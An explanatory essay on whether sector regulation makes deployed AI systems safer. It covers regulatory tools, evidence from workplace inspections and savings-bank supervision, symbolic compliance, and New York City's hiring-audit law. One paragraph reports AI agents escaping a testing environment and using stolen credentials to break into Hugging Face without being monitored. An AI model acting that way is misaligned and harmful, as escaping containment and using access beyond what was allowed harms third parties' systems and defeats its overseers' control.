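# Does sector regulation make deployed AI systems safer?

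## What sector regulation is and what would count as safer AI

Sector regulation is the rules and official supervision that apply to one industry. Medicine, banking, electricity supply and road transport each have their own laws, regulators and inspection practices, most of them older than any practical use of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in these industries now use AI systems, which are software that learns patterns from data and uses them to estimate, classify, recommend or act. Hospitals use them to predict which patients will get worse, banks to detect fraud, grid operators to forecast demand, and carmakers to steer vehicles. Each industry's existing rules apply to these uses even if the rules don't mention AI.

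People disagree about whether sector regulation makes deployed AI systems more dependable and harder to attack, or mostly adds to the files a company keeps. Deployed systems are those in real use, rather than still in development or testing.

### Rules for an industry and rules for AI

Governments can also write rules for AI in general. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which applies across industries and places its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. Many of those heavier duties have not started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments in force since July, gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for a large group of high-risk systems.

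Lawyers call general AI rules "horizontal" and single-industry rules "sectoral". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. It identifies 101 texts that deal with general-purpose AI, the kind of model that handles many tasks and underlies today's chatbots. Of these texts, 25 govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 separate provisions. Financial services has the most, with 21. Ten of the jurisdictions have no such sectoral texts.

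A quarter is probably an underestimate of how much sector regulation matters, because the survey leaves out the United States, China, and older laws that cover AI without being directed at it, such as a medical-device statute that applies to a diagnostic algorithm. The survey also found that the enforceable sectoral provisions apply to systems already running inside a supervised organisation, and that none of the provisions covering a developer's own model is enforceable.

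The line between the two kinds of rule is blurred. Singapore combines non-binding AI frameworks with sector law, and Japan relies on ministries to turn general principles into guidance for particular settings, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). In the EU, the amended AI Act gives way to sector law in places. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the European Commission may limit it where medical-device or toy rules already impose similar requirements. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) gives a technical reason for this. AI is usually one component of a larger system of hardware, software and people, so a general standard can specify a test method, but people who know the clinic or the motorway have to decide what error rate is tolerable there.

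### What regulators can do

Regulators work with a fairly small stock of tools, and most regimes combine several.

Premarket review is a regulator's check of a product before a company may sell it. The regulator can refuse approval, but has to decide before anyone knows how the product performs in ordinary use. Continuing duties, such as keeping intruders out, training staff and retesting after a change, last as long as the company sells or runs the product. They include postmarket monitoring, which means tracking a product's performance and failures once it is on sale.

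Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who examine a firm from inside and can require changes. It can lead firms to follow documents that are not legally binding. Schwab and colleagues explain that a firm that ignores advice from the financial regulator that licenses it can expect questions at the next supervisory contact. An expert reviewer told them that guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates works as binding law in practice, because a bank that disregards it risks its licence.

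Incident reporting requires companies to tell the regulator when something goes wrong, so that officials can look for patterns and open investigations. Disclosure requires a maker to give buyers or the public information about a product, and leaves them to act on it. Liability makes a company pay, usually through the courts, after its product has hurt someone. The prospect of being sued also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

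In the United States the main combinations are these:

- Medical devices face premarket review and postmarket duties under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that software counts as a device if it meets the legal definition.
- Hospital software outside that definition has mostly faced disclosure, through a certification programme for health-record systems that ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal health-IT office, describes as voluntary and cuts back.
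- Banks face supervision, which covers model risk management, the practices by which they list, test, challenge and monitor the models they rely on; the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the current text.
- Power grids face continuing duties in the form of mandatory security standards, which an industry body drafts and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves, most recently in FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).
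- Road vehicles with automated driving face incident reporting, backed by action against defects, under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration; NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* gives the terms.

### Four steps from a document to a patient

"Regulation made the system safer" can mean several things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from people having different ones in mind. It helps to separate four steps, each harder to reach than the one before:

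1. A document exists.
2. A practice changes.
3. The system performs better.
4. Fewer people come to harm.

A hospital might buy a model to predict which patients on its wards will deteriorate in the next few hours, so that a doctor can get to them early.

The document in this case is a kind of label. Since January 2025, developers offering such a tool inside certified record software have had to make 31 facts about it available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a personal website, lists these facts, which include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter on the federal proposal to end this duty, compared the label to a food label. The proposal was adopted, and the final rule starts to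 take effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from Congress's audit office. A developer reaches the first step by filling in the label and making it available, even if nobody at the hospital ever opens it.

A practice changes when someone acts differently as a result. Suppose the label shows that the model was trained on data from patients in big-city teaching hospitals, and the buyer is a small rural hospital. The buyer might then test the model on its own data, which is called local validation, change the score at which the model raises an alert, or buy a different product.

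Performance has to be measured in numbers. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the wards in a month and 50 of them deteriorate. As delivered, the model raises alerts on 200 patients, including 30 of the 50, so it catches 60% of the cases and raises 170 false alarms. After local validation the developer adjusts it, and in a similar month it raises alerts on 120 patients, including 40 of the 50 who deteriorate. It now catches more of the cases (80%) with fewer false alarms (80).

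This does not yet mean that patients are better off. If the ten extra patients see a doctor within the hour and the treatment works, fewer people die. But the number of deaths may not change if the night shift has too few staff to answer the alerts, or if nurses had already spotted those ten patients.

Evidence is plentiful at the bottom of this ladder and scarce at the top because documents are easy to count. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they coded what each text requires and of whom, and did not observe what happens in practice. Even an excellent study of this kind provides no evidence about errors or injuries. That evidence requires an outcome measure, which records what happened in use, such as errors, injuries, breaches or losses, rather than policies written or controls adopted.

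Outcome measures can also mislead. American crash reports for automated vehicles record real events, so they rank high as evidence. But NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it warns that its counts are not adjusted for either. A company with 40 crashes in ten million miles has twice as many crashes as one with 20 in a million miles, but a fifth of the crash rate.

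### Reliability and security

"Safer" also covers two properties of the system itself, reliability and AI security. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task correctly in real use. A high score in the developer's own tests is at best weak evidence of it. AI security is how well a system and its data withstand deliberate attack or misuse.

A system can be secure and still make bad predictions. A model that forecasts electricity demand may run on a guarded network that no attacker has ever entered, but if its makers trained it on mild summers, it may be badly wrong on every very hot afternoon. The hospital's model, by contrast, could predict well but have a weak password on the server that feeds it, so that an intruder could alter the blood-pressure readings or shut the system down.

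Reliability and security require different tests. Evaluators can estimate reliability by sampling ordinary cases and counting mistakes, and a rare failure barely changes the average. An attacker, however, looks for the one input or open connection that works and uses it again. Efforts to improve one property can even harm the other. A remote link that lets the developer watch for declining accuracy also gives attackers a way in, and a hospital that freezes its software to keep it secure may be freezing a model that is out of date.

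Regulators don't all use "reliability" in the same sense. Bank supervisors use it much as above, and the Federal Reserve describes comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. In the electricity industry, a "Reliability Standard" concerns the reliability of the grid. The one FERC approved in March 2026 is a security rule, with controls to verify remote users, protect their login details and detect malicious traffic. A utility could comply fully with it and still run a poor forecasting model.

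### Regulatory intensity and paper compliance

Regulatory intensity is how much a regime demands and enforces, counting approval before use, continuing duties, inspections and penalties. It has no agreed unit. US agencies must estimate the hours their information requests take, but a fall in those hours does not imply an equal fall in intensity. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* lowers the yearly estimate for the crash-reporting order from 31,319 hours to 19,208, a drop of 39%. The agency had cut duplicate reports and monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. Companies had also become quicker at completing the forms, and the agency had become better at estimating the hours. NHTSA did loosen the order by giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, though it argues that this did not hinder investigators because their follow-up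 often came days later anyway.

The wording of a rule also doesn't reliably show how binding it is. The Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from its model guidance. The Emirati guidance is also non-binding in form, but a bank can apparently lose its licence for departing from it. Coverage matters too. The American guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions through software tools with limited human direction.

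Paper compliance, which scholars also call symbolic compliance, is meeting a rule's documentation requirements without changing how the system is built, tested or used. It doesn't have to involve lying. A developer who fills in all 31 facts truthfully but sells to hospitals that file the label unread has complied on paper and stopped at the first step of the ladder.

### The question in a form that evidence could answer

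Under these definitions, a more intense sector regime makes an AI system safer if the system makes fewer errors in real use, withstands more attacks and causes less harm than it would have under a lighter one. If labelling and audits increase but error rates, breaches and injuries stay the same, the regime has not made the system safer.

Nobody can observe the same system under both regimes at once, so researchers have to use other comparisons. They can compare the years before and after a rule starts or ends, as the end of the hospital label allows. They can also compare similar products on either side of a legal line. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency now draws the boundary. The law firm Katten, in its note *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software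 Guidance Refresh*, reads this to mean that software that offers options and shows its reasoning will probably fall outside device rules, while software that issues urgent directives or hides its logic is likely to fall under them. Our deterioration model could fall on either side, depending on its design.

That comparison also illustrates the main problem, confounding, in which a third factor makes regulation look more or less effective than it is. Urgent and opaque tools may well make more serious mistakes because their task is harder. A simple count would then show more harm from the software the FDA oversees, even if the oversight helped. Comparisons between whole industries have the same problem on a larger scale.

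There are three main views on whether sector regulation makes deployed AI systems safer. The first is that it does, because companies will build and run better systems if they must prove a product before sale, monitor it afterwards and answer to officials who can stop them. The second is that it mainly produces paperwork, because writing a document is nearly always cheaper than changing a system, and regulators mostly see the documents. The third is that the result depends on the kind of rule and how it is enforced, so regulators who test performance and punish failure may improve AI, while those who only collect forms do not.

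## The view that regulation makes systems safer

People who hold this view tend to think that regulators already have most of the tools they need. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) notes that recent federal guidance did not set rules for AI in banks, but argues that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Harker was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (American Banker, *Patrick T. Harker*). The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine, and calls for "risk-based oversight that protects patients" while supporting responsible innovation.

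In September 2026, 26 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to the leaders of Congress, warning that "unchecked AI endangers Americans and could soon threaten our financial system" (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, complained that AI companies are "largely policing themselves" (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*). The attorneys general want federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents and public release of the findings, and freedom for states to keep their own laws (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*).

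The attorneys general are asking for new rules on AI developers, not for more sector regulation. But like Harker and the AMA, they believe that outside oversight makes companies take more care.

### The argument

The case behind these statements needs four premises:

1. Companies spend too little on safety when other people bear part of the harm.
2. Regulators can keep a product off the market, look inside a company and make carelessness expensive.
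3. Companies that expect an inspection change what they do.
4. The skills and routines that people built for older technology carry over to AI.

The premise about underspending is standard economics. Suppose the developer of the hospital model described earlier could fix a fault for $1 million, and the fix would prevent $3 million of harm to patients. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer only $500,000, leaving the fault alone is cheaper. A regulator with an even chance of finding the fault and the power to impose a $2 million fine would raise the expected cost of leaving it to $1.5 million, so the developer would fix it.

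The attorneys general cite a case of harm to a third party. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nguyen adds that OpenAI knew what the agents could do but didn't monitor or stop them. The episode is decent evidence that a developer can be careless with other people's systems, but it doesn't show whether regulation would have prevented the break-in.

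### What happened when inspectors came

The claims about inspection are easier to test, though the best tests come from outside AI. Confounding is a problem here too, because inspectors often go where someone has just had an accident, so the places they visit look more dangerous. Injuries also tend to fall after a spike, whether or not an inspector comes.

Random inspections in California let researchers avoid this problem. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency hadn't selected. Each control was in the same industry and part of the state as the workplace it was matched with. Where several qualified, the researchers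 chose the one closest in number of employees. All were single-site firms with at least ten workers.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs firms must keep. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if real injuries don't. For example, Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, says that recorded injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Anyone who counts AI incident reports could likewise mistake fuller reporting for more harm.

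Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the controls, and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26%. The drop lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also found no effect on employment, payroll or sales, though the data are compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall in sales to an 8.8% rise.

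Levine estimates that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. If the figure is right, many firms would have saved money by fixing their hazards without waiting for an inspector. That would weaken the premise that firms underspend on safety because others bear the cost, since they may instead have overlooked the hazards. However, the estimate relies partly on an insurer's survey of executives about indirect costs such as lost production, and some of the savings went to the insurers. The reason for underspending matters to regulators because a firm that hasn't noticed a hazard mainly needs someone to point it out, whereas a firm that is leaving the cost to others needs a penalty. Levine lists repairs and information from the inspector as possible reasons for the improvement, but the study can't separate their effects.

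Levine described random selection as the "gold standard" for evaluation, but the US Department of Labor's review of the study rates the causal evidence as only "moderate". Cal/OSHA chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they built the control group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip selected firms.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme where they could see the whole lottery, which covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, gives a smaller effect. Workplaces selected in the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the lottery and the next three. Among the roughly 80% of them that inspectors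 visited, the drop was 4%. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the finding "highly suggestive" but not yet strong.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection in the same programme led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The two estimates probably differ because of the longer period and different ways of handling workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later (24% of those that lost). The paper also estimates that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

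One inspection seems to prevent between 3% and 10% of injuries. The effect is modest, but a federal inspection cost the agency only about $3,400. Several older studies found no effect, though Levine points out that none of them had random selection. These figures also leave out whatever firms do just because an inspector might come, which the California method couldn't measure.

### What happened when supervisors left

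A study of American savings banks in the 1980s comes closer to showing what firms do when they don't expect to be checked. In September 1983 the regional body that supervised savings banks in Texas and four neighbouring states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division quit. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they split almost 500 savings banks between them. A few years later, three banks per supervisor was considered normal. Normal scrutiny took about two years to return.

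In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a 2018 draft, Federal Reserve economists Kandrac and Schlusche treat the move as a natural experiment. The affected banks lost supervisors, while savings banks elsewhere kept theirs, and both groups remained under the same federal rules. If the two groups diverged after the move, the loss of supervisors is the most likely cause.

Savings banks in the affected region increased their risky property investments, as a share of assets, by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than savings banks elsewhere, and the gap had passed 7 points by the end of 1985. They also expanded their total assets by 15% to 21% more.

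These banks looked slightly safer because their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets relative to banks elsewhere. But the increase came from accounting devices, such as counting as capital the deferred losses on assets they had sold. Without such items, their capital fell by about one percentage point, at a time when savings banks' regulatory capital averaged only about 3.5%.

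At the start of 1986, the other regions agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. Extra risk stopped building up when they arrived.

Kandrac and Schlusche tested whether falling oil prices could explain the increase in risk, since Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. They compared Arkansas with Missouri, a neighbour outside the region, because neither state produced much oil, and found the same pattern. They also looked at commercial banks of similar size and business in the affected region. Those banks faced the same local economy but had a different supervisor, and they showed no such increase in risk.

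The economists estimate the damage at roughly 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. In a calculation they call naive, they worked out how strongly each kind of risk predicted failure in the other regions, then applied those odds to the extra risk in this one. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reports the same overall pattern. Because the insurance fund, and ultimately taxpayers, paid for the failures, this case fits the premise about underspending much better than the California one.

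In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser matched the largest banks in a region, which get more supervisory attention, with otherwise similar banks that get less. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and were less volatile, but they grew as fast and earned as much.

The evidence for inspection and supervision is therefore fairly good. It supports direct checks by officials more than it supports written rules, since the savings banks were under the same rules throughout. None of these studies tests the power to keep a product off the market.

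### Does it carry over to AI?

The premise about carrying over is the weakest of the four. A worker with a broken wrist knows about it and has a reason to file a claim, and a bank's bad loans turn into losses sooner or later, but a model's mistakes may never be noticed. The hospital model in the earlier example, as delivered, missed 20 of the 50 patients who deteriorated. Ward staff would have seen 20 patients get worse, which happens every month in any hospital, but neither they nor an inspector walking through would have seen any sign that the software had failed.

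AI systems can also change after an inspection. A guard fitted to a saw is usually still there a year later, which may partly explain why the Californian improvement lasted. But a developer can update a model the week after an inspection, and even a model that nobody touches can get worse as the patients change. GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers, similarly argues that agentic AI strains three assumptions behind the bank regulators' long-standing letter on models: that models are fairly static, have a limited job and make decisions that someone can reconstruct afterwards.

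Security is further still from the evidence. An unguarded machine doesn't go looking for the hazard that the inspector missed, but an attacker does.

Federal bank regulators have been reluctant to apply their old routines to agentic AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) says regulators have signalled that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but argues that banks must still confront the risks.

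The usual reply is that the old questions still apply, even if they are harder to answer. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* lists them: how does the model work, how does the bank test and monitor it, who is accountable, and how does the bank oversee outside suppliers? The association accepts that the existing frameworks will have to adapt. As a trade body, it may simply prefer rules its members already know, but all its questions would make sense for the hospital model too. State bank regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, are already trying something like this. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, describes questions, documents and risk tiers that their umbrella group has published for examiners.

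The savings banks are also better evidence than the California inspections that regulation can work when errors are hidden. A weak property loan looks fine until the borrower stops paying, and these banks were also making their accounts look better than they were. The staff who arrived in 1986 still ended the extra risk, although they had no inside knowledge of the banks they visited. Continuing supervision should also work better than a single visit when a product keeps changing.

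But that supervision depended on people who could judge whether a loan was good. The savings-bank regulator also employed a separate group of examiners, who checked financial reports for technical breaches and, according to Kandrac and Schlusche, paid little attention to whether the bank was sound. An official who asks a hospital for its model's validation report and only records that it arrived is working like those examiners. Judging the model as the supervisors judged loans would require running it on the hospital's own patients and counting how many it missed.

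## The view that regulation mainly produces paperwork

People who hold this view expect most regulators to end up working like the savings-bank examiners who checked reports for technical breaches. They think this can happen even when companies are honest and officials work hard, because a document is cheaper to produce than a better system and easier to inspect.

Suppose a rule requires the hospital in the earlier example to "manage the risks" of its deterioration model. The hospital can set up a committee, adopt a policy and keep minutes, and an inspector can confirm all of that in an afternoon. Somebody would have to follow a thousand patients for a month to find out whether the model catches 30 or 40 of the 50 who deteriorate, so both the hospital and the inspector have good reasons to do no more than the paperwork.

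### Where the argument comes from

Scholars worked out this argument long before companies used much AI, by studying employment law, auditing and corporate crime.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* examines how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She argued that the law was vague about what counted as compliance, that it regulated procedures more than results, and that the government enforced it weakly. Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. An equal-opportunity office signals that the employer takes the law seriously, but managers may go on hiring much as they did before.

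Edelman's later work found that judges, who also had no clear definition of compliance, increasingly treated an employer's policies and grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the procedures worked. By creating the procedures that courts came to accept, employers in effect helped to decide what the law required of them.

Edelman didn't think these structures were always empty, since the people who staff an equal-opportunity office may push for real change. Her 1992 evidence covers only the first step of the ladder. She surveyed 346 organisations about when they had created their offices and rules, so her data can't show how many people those employers treated unfairly.

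Inspections don't necessarily solve the problem, as the British accounting professor Michael Power explained in *The Audit Society* (1997). The book describes how audits spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Because auditors can't recheck everything an organisation does, they check its system of control instead: whether a procedure exists, whether somebody signed the form, whether a manager reviewed it. The audit then supports an opinion about the system, but outsiders often take it as a verdict on the results.

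Power saw two ways this could go wrong. The organisation may give the auditors their own department to deal with, while everyone else works as before. Or meeting the audit's demands may displace the work itself. The second is easy to overlook because practice does change, though not for the better. For example, if a bank's modellers spend most of the week on validation files, they have less time to examine the models.

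Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, added a financial motive in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often treats a company more leniently after an offence if it had a compliance programme, and federal sentencing guidelines allow a lower fine. But courts can't easily distinguish a working programme from one that is only for show, so a company can get the lower fine with either. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct. She warned that lower expected penalties would weaken deterrence, while companies would spend heavily on programmes that don't work. She also noted that lawyers and consultants make money from selling these programmes.

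AI seems likely to make all of this worse. Words like "fair" and "appropriate" are at least as vague when applied to a model as to a manager, and a model's mistakes are often harder to see.

### What New York City asks of employers

The best documented AI case is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers hiring software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or sort people who apply for a job or promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have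 to provide one.

The required test compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's implementing rule includes an example audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. An employer who published those figures would have met the audit requirement and could keep using the tool under this law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its question-and-answer document, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms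 that employers don't have to take any specific action on the results. Other laws do ban discrimination, but a different city agency enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

The department doesn't approve auditors, and the company that built the tool isn't required to have it audited. The public can complain to the department about a missing audit, summary or notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

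Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Under the city's rule, it does so in only three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

Two employers can buy the same hiring software and only one of them will need an audit. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the interview and CV 30% each, so it needs one. The second gives the score and the interview 40% each and the CV 20%. It needs no audit as long as the score is never used to overrule anyone, because the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't tell which employer they are dealing with.

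### Why a missing audit proves so little

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers were responding a few months after enforcement began. For the study, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for the documents of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

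About 95% of these employers had no visible audit, but that doesn't mean they were all breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use any hiring software, may use it in a way that falls outside the three situations, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It may also be in violation because it has never heard of the law, is still waiting for an auditor, or has chosen not to publish a finished audit. All of these cases look the same from outside. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which they can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

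Of the 26 employers that replied when asked directly, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right, but nobody outside the companies can check.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone who sues them for discrimination. The researchers estimate that ignoring Local Law 144 would cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits did. This pattern is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it.

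Later evidence weakens that suspicion a little. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit report they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 separate audits, 53% of which included at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, each of which contains many ratios, so it isn't directly comparable with nine in 386. But it shows that plenty of companies published numbers that could embarrass them.

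### What the published audits measure

The audits that do exist are less informative than they appear. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out, but not to estimate how including them could change the results.

Missing data on applicants' sex or race can change the ratio a lot. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and that another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to about 1.27. The researchers did this calculation for the audits that disclosed enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could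 have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they made the more realistic assumption that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

For tools that give scores, the test also uses the wrong cut-off. Auditors have to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The audited ratio would be 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

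The law permits "test data" when there is too little data from real applicants for a statistically meaningful audit, and 16% of the reports used it instead. In one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are roughly equal across groups whatever the tool does, so this audit contained no information about the tool. It may still have been lawful, because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection chose not to set requirements for test data, to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices".

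This is close to what Power described, an audit that works as a procedure but reveals very little about its subject. Companies nevertheless presented such audits as reassurance. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit from that firm in which a tool had failed anything.

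### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations.

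Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add an important detail about those 32 companies. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all of them as having published audits. So the department was checking employers who had come forward, and an employer who had posted nothing wasn't part of the exercise. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

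Otherwise the department mostly waited for complaints, and complaining was difficult. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer who had allegedly broken the law. Even a perfect helpline might not have produced many complaints, because applicants who get no notice usually can't tell that a tool was used.

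The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that receives few complaints and rarely looks for violations wouldn't have much evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

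Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's review, as Timko and Schmidt report it, found that the law allows proactive enforcement. The law's text seems to support the Comptroller, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations and doesn't require a complaint first.

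Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare. Enforcement may soon increase. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a department with a new and more aggressive commissioner, a bigger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the commissioner's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. But the department must divide its attention between hiring software, pricing and subscriptions, and a law firm that sells compliance advice has an interest in predicting a crackdown.

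### How much this says about stricter regimes

Defenders of sector regulation can reply that Local Law 144 is a poor test of it. The law governs one activity across all industries, so it isn't strictly sector regulation. It also addresses bias, whereas the question here is about reliability and security. More importantly, it demands very little. No official reviews a tool before an employer uses it, no examiner visits afterwards, and no result, however bad, counts as a failure. The FDA can keep a device off the market, and a bank supervisor can keep asking questions until the answers improve. The failure of a disclosure duty that the city barely enforced doesn't show that those powers fail too. At most, it suggests that similar duties, such as the disclosure labels for hospital software, may also fail.

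Edelman's theory supports this reply. It predicts symbolic compliance when a law has a vague scope, regulates procedure rather than results, and is weakly enforced. Local Law 144 has all three weaknesses. The theory gives much less reason to expect symbolic compliance under a law that sets a clear performance standard and punishes companies that miss it.

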